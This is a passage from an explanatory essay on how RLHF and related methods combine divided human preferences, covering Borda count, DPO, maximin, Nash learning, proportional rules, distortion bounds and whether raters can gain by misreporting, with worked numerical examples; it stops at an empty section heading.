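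The Pell Grant example has only two options, so a simple majority vote gives the same result as the Borda count, and the example is not really an objection to the Borda count in particular. Adding a compromise doesn't help. If eight richer students prefer no mention to one sentence, and one sentence to a full explanation, while two poorer students have the opposite order, then no mention gets 16 Borda points, one sentence gets 10 and the full explanation gets 4. The company would do better to let the chatbot ask about a student's finances, so that the model can use this hidden context.

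The Borda count and average utility sometimes agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they rank responses in the same order if raters' departures from each response's average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with a mild condition on its shape. This would be true if raters all wanted the same thing but made random errors of the same typical size, but not if one response were a plain recipe that everyone found adequate and another were a joke that half the raters loved and half found insulting. So the two rules are most likely to differ on the responses that divide people.

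Borda count uses only a response's position in each rater's ranking. A response's Borda score is its average percentile across raters, where the bottom of a rater's ranking is near 0 and the top is near 1. A rater who finds a response slightly worse than the others and a rater who finds it unbearable both place it last, so they lower its average by the same amount.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a case in which the Borda count disagrees with average utility even though every majority agrees with it:

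| Option | Value to raters | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Option a is worth more than twice as much as b on average, and 60% of raters prefer it to each alternative. Option b still wins the Borda count because it beats c by 90% to 10%. (The win rates count a comparison of an option with itself as a tie.)

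### Why a better formula can't recover average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons don't, in general, contain enough information to find the average utility, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with a different one would not solve this problem. Their proof uses two responses, one of which is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the other response is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, so its average value is 1. In another population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. Raters in both populations choose each response 50% of the time. Any method that uses only these choices must treat the populations alike, and will be wrong about at least one of them.

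This proof assumes that raters always choose the response they value more. If they are sometimes inconsistent, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, how often they choose a response gives some indication of how strongly they prefer it. But pooling the labels loses this information too. Suppose 20% of raters choose A nine times out of ten, and the other 80% choose B six times out of ten. Overall, they choose A half the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5). According to the Bradley–Terry formula, the small group favours A by 2.20 points and the large group favours B by 0.41, so A is better by about 0.1 on average. If the groups' preferences were reversed, B would be better by the same amount, but the pooled labels would still split 50/50.

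Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any smooth relationship between utility and choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of rater in a population, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons from each rater are enough, given certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. Both approaches require a developer to link multiple judgements to the same person, which is impossible in an anonymous pool with one comparison from each rater, however large the pool is.

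Even linked labels would reveal utility only if raters chose more consistently when they cared more. A careful rater may choose the shorter of two answers every time while hardly caring which one she gets, and a student who needs the Pell Grant may occasionally click on the wrong response. The numbers 50 and −1 in the Pell Grant example represent how much the information matters in people's lives, and statistical analysis of their clicks can't recover those numbers without an assumption about how clicks relate to welfare.

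### DPO with mixed preferences

DPO has no separate reward model, but it gives each response an implicit score, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with enough data, these scores put responses in the same order as the Borda count. Training therefore multiplies the probability of the Borda winner by the largest factor, though that response may still be rare afterwards if the starting model almost never produced it.

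In one of their examples, 90% of people like a response slightly more than the alternative (1 point against 0.5), and the other 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). The response averages −0.1 and the alternative 0.5, so the alternative is better on average. If raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, they pick the offensive response 56% of the time, and DPO favours it. If the two responses are equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the trained model produces the offensive one about 92% of the time.

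Another example concerns summaries. A third of users strongly prefer long ones, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length:

| Length | Users who like long summaries | Users who like short summaries | Users who like medium summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

DPO ranks the medium summary first, which Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". The margin is tiny because raters prefer medium to each alternative only 50.3% of the time. If the model starts out equally likely to write each kind of summary and β is 0.1, training would raise the share of medium summaries from 33% to only about 36%.

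Shirali and colleagues also looked for a version of DPO that would maximise average utility. They found one that works when a member of every group labels every pair, but it learns only from pairs on which all the groups agree. Suppose one group chooses A over B 90% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. Both choose A in 36% of cases and both choose B in 6%, so unanimous labels favour A by 6 to 1. These odds are the product of the groups' separate odds, 9 to 1 and 2 to 3, and their logarithm is the sum of the groups' utility differences. The response that wins more of the unanimous labels is therefore the one with the higher total utility.

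They then proved that with more than three groups, any direct loss of this kind must ignore every comparison on which groups disagree. A method meant to serve people with different preferences would learn only from the cases where they chose the same response. A developer can avoid this by training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores, though this takes more computation.

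When Shirali and colleagues tried the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its ranking matched the true average in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. The raters were simulated, and the researchers resampled their choices until all three types agreed. Real people with settled views would often keep disagreeing however many times a developer asked, so in a group with a fixed 60/40 split, the method might have no data.

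A less demanding correction needs only pairs of labels from the same rater, which can be used to estimate how widely preferences vary. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between pooled training and averaging as a variance term that depends on this spread. The correction reduces the gap but does not remove it.

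### Is Borda count a bad rule?

B's victory in the five-rater example can be defended. Every rater ranks B first or second, while two rank A last. If A is a joke that those two find degrading, a developer has a good reason to choose B. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over narrower majority support. They also mention the standard criticism that such a rule rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

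Bland output is sometimes the right choice for a shared product. In the summaries example, a model that maximised average utility would write long summaries about half of the time and short ones the other half. Users with strong preferences would get 2 points on average and the remaining third would get nothing, whereas medium summaries would give everyone 1. Someone who cares about the worst-off users could reasonably choose the medium summaries. For poetry, however, the same rule could give every reader an inoffensive but forgettable poem.

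A Borda count does not take into account how strongly raters feel, which also has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under this rule, raters gain no influence simply by caring more, although they may still gain by misreporting their order of preference.

The Borda count's dependence on which other responses are included is much harder to defend. Using the number of responses ranked between A and B to measure how strongly a rater prefers A makes some sense if those responses are a fair sample of the alternatives, but not if they are six paraphrases of one poor answer. A developer who deliberately chose the Borda count would have to decide which responses to include and remove near-copies, but one who believes the reward model only estimates quality has no reason to do either.

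Wojtowicz and colleagues write that standard RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of learning from preferences is also a rule for making group decisions, whether or not its designers intended it to be. Borda count is therefore one option among several, and developers adopted it because the Bradley–Terry loss was convenient.

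The same comparisons could be used with a different voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer can compute either a Borda or a Copeland ranking from the share of raters who prefer one response to the other in each pair. Those shares aren't enough for rules that depend on whole rankings, such as counting first choices. For example, two raters who rank three responses B, A, C and C, A, B produce the same shares as two who rank them A, B, C and C, B, A, but A is nobody's first choice in the first group and one rater's first choice in the second. A developer with several labels per pair could compute both the Borda and Copeland winners for each prompt and have people examine the prompts where they differ before training on either.

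## What would other ways of combining preferences do for minorities?

Suppose a model can give one of three responses, X, Y or Z, to a question that divides its users. For 60% of them, the responses are worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5, where 1 is ideal and 0 is worthless. For the other 40%, they are worth 0, 0.6 and 1.0.

| Rule | Response chosen | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
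| Majority vote or Borda count | X | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Highest average utility | Z | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Maximin | Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

Defenders of X think everyone should have an equal say, however much they stand to gain or lose. Defenders of Z think a benefit counts the same whoever receives it, so the smaller group can outweigh the larger one if its members have enough more at stake. Maximin chooses whatever is best for the group that fares worst, which suits people who think nobody should do badly so that others can do very well.

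### Looking after the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns maximin into a training method. The method first groups raters by their choices. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The procedure then assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their comparisons, refits each reward model to its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

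Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. A group's size has no effect at this stage.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested maximin training with GPT-4 acting as the raters. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of that group's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. After maximin training, the language model beat its starting version 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Ordinary training on the ten-to-one mixture gave 55% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

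In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas no response in the opening example is ideal for everyone.

Maximin also requires a common scale for the groups, which comparisons don't provide. A Bradley–Terry reward model predicts the same choices if someone adds 0.5 to all its scores. If the 60% group's values become 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0, maximin switches from Y to Z, even though no rater's choices change. A developer could set each group's worst response to 0 and its best to 1. Maximin would then select Y, but this scaling assumes both groups care equally about the question.

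### Can a small group hold everyone else back?

Maximin ignores group size, so it would still choose Y if the 40% group shrank to 1%. In every 1,000 people, 990 would each get 0.3 less than under X so that ten could each get 0.6 more. A group that dislikes nearly everything could do more damage. Suppose 1% of users value X, Y and Z at 0.1 and a curt refusal at 0.35, while everyone else values the refusal at 0.3. Maximin would choose the refusal because it leaves no group below 0.3, while every other option leaves the 1% at 0.1.

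MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' average rewards over all prompts, so a group that does well on most questions can't veto the answers to the rest. This is a good reply to the worry about vetoes by groups that sometimes lose, but not by a group that is dissatisfied with the answers to almost all prompts.

A developer could also use a less extreme rule. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe methods for optimising weighted p-means, a family of averages with the formula

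(sum over groups of share × value^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p becomes more negative it approaches the value for the worst-off group. At p = −1, Y wins the opening example with 0.66, against 0.63 for Z and 0 for X. If the minority is 1% of users and values X at 0.1 instead of 0, X wins with 0.92. So the group's size matters again, although a group that values a response at exactly 0 can still block it.

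Choosing p is another moral decision. Shapira and colleagues suggest computing a small portfolio of policies so that, for each of a wide range of rules, at least one policy is close to the best. People could then compare what the policies do before choosing one.

Developers could also leave out very small groups, but this might exclude a religious minority. MaxMin-RLHF already has something like a size limit, because the developer sets the number of groups. If there are only two, a distinctive 1% of raters will be grouped with many others, whereas a few eccentric raters might get their own group if there are fifty. Maximin is easier to defend when the worst-off group faces serious harm, such as dangerous medical advice, than when that group just finds most answers too chatty.

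### A policy that no other policy beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets up a game between two policies that answer the same prompt, instead of scoring responses one at a time. A preference model, trained on comparisons, estimates how often people would prefer one policy's response to the other's. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no rival would beat more than half the time. In the paper's main algorithm, the model improves by competing against a mixture of its current and starting versions.

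This method works well when majority preferences form a cycle. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters. Twelve prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, so each option loses to another. The equilibrium policy produces B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. Any rival policy would win exactly half of its comparisons against that mixture. Social choice theorists, who study methods of making group decisions, call this rule maximal lotteries.

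When there is a Condorcet winner, however, the equilibrium always produces it. X wins 60% of the vote against both Y and Z, so Nash learning without a penalty for leaving the starting model always produces X. The other 40% never get a response they prefer, just as they wouldn't under the Borda count, and a majority of 51% would have the same effect. Nash learning removes some odd results of scoring responses, but it doesn't protect a minority from a consistent majority.

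### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the model to produce each response roughly in proportion to how many people rank it first. The simplest way would be to pick a user at random and give that person's favourite, which would produce X 60% of the time and Z 40%.

Pairwise results don't show how many people rank each response first. In the opening example, they show only that X beats Y, X beats Z and Y beats Z, each by 60% to 40%.

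Kim and colleagues therefore work from the largest share that could rank each response first. Anyone whose favourite is Y would choose it over every rival, so Y's share of first choices can't exceed its worst result in a head-to-head comparison:

1. Find each response's worst result. These are 60% for X, 40% for Y and 40% for Z.
2. Divide each figure by their total, 140%. The model should produce X 43% of the time, and Y and Z 29% each.

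Both groups' favourites appear 71% as often as exact proportionality would require. The 60% group gets an average value of 0.77 and the 40% group gets 0.46. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method that uses only these pairwise results can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, so the guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. With ten responses, the limit is 20%.

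Any such guarantee also conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner, because producing Z even occasionally means not always producing X. The method has a setting that moves it gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice.

Kim and colleagues tested a proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The films chosen by RLHF and Nash learning beat a randomly chosen film in about 78% and 77% of comparisons, but neither method ever chose some people's favourites. The proportional method's choices won only 60% of comparisons, but it chose every favourite at least about 49% as often as people ranked it first.

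The gains were less consistent for a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on preferences GPT-4.1 had labelled. When groups differed in the style they wanted, the least well-represented group got 50% of its share, compared with 38% under DPO. When groups differed in expertise, it got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO.

A proportional rule suits questions of taste better than questions of fact, since a model shouldn't repeat a misconception in proportion to how many people believe it. Even on a moral question, someone who asks once gets one answer, and may not care that other users get a different one.

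### How much average benefit can a method lose?

Gölz and colleagues compare methods by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users' average utility is always at least half of the best achievable.

In their model, each user gives each response a value u between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability σ(β(u_A − u_B)). The temperature, β, measures how reliably people choose what they value more. (It is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF and DPO, which has the same symbol.) If users would choose a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1 in 1% of cases, β is about 4.6.

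The distortion of Nash learning is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. At β = 4.6 it is about 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the best possible average, given enough data. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method has a better guarantee.

The proof of that limit depends on a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose 19% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A is then worth 0.19 on average and each of the others only 0.08. But with β at 4.6, every pair of responses splits the raters almost exactly 50/50, so the pooled labels can't be used to tell A from the rest. With many responses to choose from, a method will probably not pick A.

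RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. If nothing limits how far the model can move from its starting version, their distortion is at least about β when β is large. Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of Nash learning's distortion, or about 5.5 at β = 4.6. When the model must stay near its starting version, as it does in practice, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. This is in addition to the unlimited loss, already mentioned, when the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently.

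The exponential result arises when most comparisons involve a response that the model can hardly ever give. Suppose the developer's comparisons nearly always include a response C, but the starting model almost never produces C and can't move far enough to produce it often. Training then mainly affects the choice between A and B:

| Share of users | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
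| 96.5% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 4.6, B beats C in 4.4% of comparisons and A beats C in 4.3%, so the reward model scores B slightly higher and RLHF favours B. But A has an average value of 0.21 and B only 0.035, about a sixth as much. In a direct comparison, users would choose A over B 71% of the time. Nash learning would choose A, because it compares the policies the model could actually adopt. Here RLHF gives a tiny minority its favourite and leaves almost everyone else worse off, so its mistakes don't always favour the majority.

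These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close real training comes to them. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can do in the more natural setup where the compared responses come from the starting model itself.

Low distortion doesn't mean a method is fair, either. Always choosing X in the opening example gives an average of 0.60 when 0.70 was possible, a ratio of only 1.17, but it leaves 40% of users with nothing. Gölz and colleagues accept that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

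More reliable raters can make the result worse, because the more consistently people choose, the less we can learn from their choices about how much they care. If users in the opening example choose with β = 2, Z narrowly beats both X and Y, so Nash learning picks Z, the response with the best average. At β = 4.6, X beats Y 50.3% of the time and Z 55% of the time, so Nash learning picks X.

### Separate answers for separate groups

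All these methods give everyone the same policy. If a developer could tell the two groups apart, it could give X to the 60% and Z to the 40%, and everyone would get 1.0. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners who disagree and go to different restaurants.

Training separately for each group is simple if each user belongs to only one. But a user might be young, a parent and an expert, and can receive only one answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, solve this by keeping a separate policy and weight for each group. When a user arrives, the algorithm mixes the policies of that user's groups, then updates all of them from a single comparison. With enough data, every group gets the best distortion guarantee that Gölz and colleagues had proved for the population as a whole.

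Brodkey and colleagues tested the groupwise method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and knowledge of coffee. They scored each policy by how far the worst-served group fell short of its own best single policy, where 1 means no shortfall. The groupwise method scored 1.08 and Nash learning scored 1.28. An untrained policy that served the four coffees equally often scored 1.12, so Nash learning, which optimises for the whole population, was worse for the worst-served group than no training. In a second test, with language-model ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the groupwise method scored 1.07 and Nash learning scored 1.36.

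The developer has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Small groups also need a lot of data. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for a group that makes up 2% of users takes about 50 times as many raters in total as guaranteeing it for the whole population. Because success is measured by averages within each group, the method may also do little for people who disagree with the rest of their group. That is a serious limitation if the groups are demographic, because age, race and gender are poor predictors of what an individual rater thinks.

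Giving people separate answers also can't settle questions where the answer one person gets affects someone else. An employer who wants reasons to reject Roma applicants shouldn't get them just because other employers want them too.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes respond to these conflicts by saying that Kenneth Arrow proved fair group decisions to be impossible. His theorem, published in 1951, is about rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into one collective ranking. Arrow wanted such a rule to meet these conditions:

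- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C.

Only a dictatorship, which follows one person's preferences regardless of everyone else's, meets all of these conditions. A standard reward model gives each response a number, so its ranking is always consistent. The Borda count also preserves unanimous preferences, so it must violate the last condition, as it did earlier when adding C to the comparisons reversed the order of A and B. No loss function can produce a collective ranking that avoids this result.

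But the theorem doesn't show that every rule is equally bad. Conitzer and colleagues explain that relaxing the last condition allows many reasonable rules. The theorem doesn't cover average utility or maximin, because they compare how much people gain, which rankings don't show. A method that gives different users different answers doesn't need a single collective ranking. Some disagreements also have a structure that prevents majority preferences from going round in a circle, as when every user has an ideal length for a summary and prefers summaries closer to it.

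Researchers can also ask which individual conditions, or axioms, a reward model should satisfy. Pareto optimality requires the model to respect unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to rank every pair as the majority does, if some possible reward function can produce that ranking. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues prove that standard training can violate both axioms and offer a rule based on Copeland's method that satisfies them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the trade-offs of imposing them.

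Neither axiom helps the 40% in the opening example. The two groups disagree about every pair, so Pareto optimality doesn't constrain the ranking, and pairwise majority consistency requires X, Y, Z. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* takes it as obvious that a final ranking should agree with majority preferences. That is reasonable for a vote between equals with similar stakes, but much less reasonable when most users are slightly inconvenienced and a few lose something important.

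Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose a rule for combining preferences. They expect this to be fairer, to produce more accurate feedback on factual questions and to win wider public acceptance. In one proposal, several raters rank the same responses, and an explicit voting rule combines their rankings before reward-model training. In another, a model learns to predict individual raters' scores, and the developer then combines its predictions for a simulated population that matches the people affected.

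Social choice theory offers many rules but doesn't determine which to use. With the 23 voters from earlier, the Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, elects A. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the circle and elects B. Still, a company that has to state which rule it uses also has to justify that choice.

### How much testing has there been with real raters?

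The experiments with real people's ratings of films and coffee involved simple choices between a few fixed items. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* includes a more realistic language task, summarising text, but results on summarisation are weak evidence about rival moral groups. The MaxMin-RLHF experiments all used simulated raters. None of these studies trained a language model on a large, divided set of real raters and then asked members of each group whether the model served them better.

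Another gap, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), is that most research connecting alignment with social choice treats the options as an unstructured list, whereas a language model can produce endless variations on the same answer. A rule that works well for 20 films may behave differently when half the options are paraphrases.

Researchers could run a first test without collecting new ratings by using PRISM, whose ratings Kirk and colleagues used for their simulated panels. They could apply maximin, Nash learning and the proportional rule to those ratings, then compare how highly each group had rated the models that each rule selected.

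## Can raters gain by misreporting their preferences?

The rules for combining preferences described so far all assume that raters report their true preferences. But a rater who cares how the model behaves may get a result she likes better by giving false answers. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard reward models roughly follow the Borda count, which can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

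### Lying about a rival response

In the earlier Borda example, three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins, although three of the five prefer A. Two of those three can change the result by claiming to prefer C to B:

| What the raters report | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Two of the first three report A, C, B | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
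| All of the first three report A, C, B, and the other two report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

The two raters lie only when the developer shows them B and C. They choose C, which takes two points from B. With the same training settings as before, the model would now produce A about 15 times as often as B, instead of producing B about 21 times as often as A.

The last row shows why lying is risky. If all three of A's supporters lie, the other two raters can respond by putting C first, because they would rather have C than A. C then wins, even though all five raters prefer B to C.

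A single rater who lies also has little effect in a large pool. With 5,000 raters in the same proportions, B leads A by 1,000 points and each liar reduces that lead by only one, so more than 1,000 raters would have to lie to put A ahead.

The incentive to misreport also depends on the developer's other choices. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A wins when raters answer honestly, so its supporters have no reason to lie.

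Whether raters can gain by misreporting also depends on how strongly training favours the top response. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities implied by their reward scores, without favouring the higher-scoring response any further. They prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof in this case if raters always choose the response they prefer and the model later faces the same mix of choices as the raters did.

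In the Borda example, the lie about B and C leaves A's total win rate at 1.2 and transfers wins from B to C. If the rater who lies values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0, her lie lowers the average value to her of the model's choices across the three possible pairs from 0.63 to 0.57. She gains from lying only when reinforcement learning turns A's small lead over B into a large one.

### Exaggerating under maximin

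Maximin protects the group that fares worst, which gives every group a reason to look badly off. Suppose the majority values response X at 1 and response Y at 0, while the minority values X at 0.4 and Y at 1. If the model produces X with probability p, the majority's average value is p and the minority's is

0.4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

Maximin makes the two groups' values equal, so p is 62.5% and each group gets 0.625. If the minority instead claims that X is worth 0, its reported value is 1 − p, and p falls to 50%. The minority's true value rises to 0.7 and the majority's falls to 0.5.

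The majority can also misreport its preferences. If it claims to value X at only 0.5 and the minority reports honestly, the model produces X 91% of the time to make up for the majority's apparent dissatisfaction.

A developer could try to prevent this by rescaling each group's values so that its worst response counts as 0 and its best as 1. In this example, rescaling would treat X as worthless to the minority, and the model would produce X 50% of the time, which gives the minority the same benefit as lying.

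*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single rater can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, the maximin method described earlier. Its example has two raters and two responses with two features, which could be warmth and detail. The first response has 0.5 points of each, and the second has 0.75 points of warmth and no detail. One rater cares only about warmth, so she values the responses at 0.5 and 0.75. The other cares equally about both features, so he values them at 0.5 and 0.375.

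If both raters report honestly, the method chooses the first response, which gives each of them 0.5. But if the first rater claims to dislike detail as much as she likes warmth, that response appears to be worth nothing to her. The method then chooses the second response, which she actually prefers.

### Can a rater exaggerate by choosing between two responses?

Most raters in RLHF only choose between two responses and never state how much each is worth to them, but they can still exaggerate their preferences. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, so a rater who always makes the same choice appears to care more.

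Suppose five raters compare A and B many times. Four slightly prefer B and choose it 60% of the time, while the fifth slightly prefers A and chooses it 60% of the time. A then wins 44% of the comparisons. If the fifth rater starts choosing A every time, A wins 52% and the reward model scores it above B. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model's probability of producing A rises from 8% to 69%.

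Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a developer pools labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, a rater can always gain a little more from this kind of exaggeration, however much she has already overstated her preferences.

Calling this lying seems harsh, because the developer asked which response was better, and a rater who always picks the one she prefers has answered that question. She has misreported only in the sense that, under the formula, someone with a weak preference would sometimes pick the other response.

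If the other four raters also become consistent, A's share drops to 20%. The labels then show which response each person prefers but not how strongly. Raters can no longer exaggerate, but developers also lose the information they would need to protect a minority with more at stake.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Changing the voting rule can't remove every incentive to lie. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved this for rules that meet three conditions:

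- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- The rule always selects one winner, without using chance.
- At least three different options can win.

The only strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. Some rules are also strategyproof if preferences have a suitable structure or the rule can use chance. The theorem doesn't show how often a voter would gain by lying, or whether they could work out which lie to tell.

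Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show how much value RLHF can lose by removing raters' incentive to misreport. They prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable total value, where k is the number of raters, no matter how many comparisons it uses.

For example, suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. All ten value a compromise response at 0.99. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, but a dictator would choose their own favourite, which has a total value of about 1. Picking the dictator at random doesn't help, because any of the ten would reject the compromise.

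Ignoring incentives can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues examine Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' total value. In a version of their example with ten raters, response A is worth almost 1 to each of nine raters and nothing to the tenth. Response B is worth a tiny amount to the tenth rater and nothing to the others. B also has a feature that none of them care about, such as a mention of a particular brand.

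The tenth rater claims to value that feature at 9, the most the method allows. B's reported total is then slightly higher than A's, so the method chooses B and nearly all the value is lost. This result depends on a limit high enough to let the liar claim nine times what anyone else feels. If A were worth 2 to each of the nine, the method would still choose A despite the same lie.

### Replacing the average with a median

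Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that makes extreme claims much less useful. It describes each response by a list of features and works as follows:

1. Estimate how much weight each rater gives to each feature, using only that rater's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters instead of the average.
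4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

Suppose five raters give warmth weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the last rater claims a weight of 100, the average rises to 20 but the median is still 1. She could move the median only by claiming a weight below 1, which would make the model less warm.

The method is exactly strategyproof when its estimates are perfect. Estimation errors in real data can leave a small incentive to lie, but the limit on what a rater can gain by lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Each rater's comparisons also have to cover the whole range of behaviour the model might adopt, because a lie could push the model towards responses that an honest group would never choose.

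The proof assumes that each rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can adjust each feature independently. A model can't do this with brevity and detail, for example, because a very short answer can't contain much detail.

If both assumptions hold and the estimates are perfect, only the sign of each median matters. For warmth, a positive median makes the model as warm as possible, and a negative one makes it as cold as possible. With an odd number of raters, the method is therefore a separate majority vote on each feature, which the minority loses even if it cares far more about that feature.

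Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the best average value as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. Their proof assumes that the median is close to the average in a large group, which is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the middle but not when they are lopsided. In the earlier Pell Grant example, information about the grant is worth −1 to 80% of students and 50 to the rest. The median stays at −1 however many students take part, so the method would never mention the grant, even though the average value of doing so is 9.2.

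### Charging raters for their influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses money to discourage raters from lying. Each rater divides 100% between the possible responses instead of choosing one. In the paper's example, one rater's honest opinion is 60% for the first response and 40% for the second, while everyone else's is 20% and 80%.

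The rule takes the lowest percentage that anyone gives each response, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With honest reports, the lowest figures are 20% and 40%, which become 33% and 67%. If the lone dissenter instead reports about 87/13, the lowest figures are 20% and 13%, which become 60% and 40%. This is exactly the result he wanted, and he gets it however many people disagree with him.

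Park and colleagues would charge each rater for the harm her report causes the others, following the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory. Suppose one rater says that getting A instead of B is worth $3 to her, and two others each say that getting B is worth $1. A wins because $3 is more than $2, and the first rater pays the $2 that the others lose. If A were really worth only $1.50 to her, claiming $3 would leave her 50 cents worse off than telling the truth.

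Park and colleagues prove that each rater then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. They assume that a rater cares only about how close the combined result is to her own opinion and how much she pays. They note that most existing RLHF doesn't charge raters, but suggest that a government could do so through taxes, or a company by adjusting raters' pay.

Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. They could also be unfair, because only raters who change the result would pay. A $2 charge would deter a poorly paid rater more than a rich one who cared equally about the answer.

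Other payment schemes reward raters for informative answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions Bayesian truth serum and output agreement, which developers can use when they have no correct answer to check against. Under Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answers and predict others' answers, and they are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

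Output agreement pays a rater for matching another rater, which can penalize honest dissent. If 60% of raters find a joke offensive, a rater who doesn't will match a random colleague 40% of the time by answering honestly and 60% of the time by lying. These schemes also work better against laziness than against manipulation, because a small bonus won't deter someone who cares more about influencing the model than about the money.

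### Letting one rater decide at random

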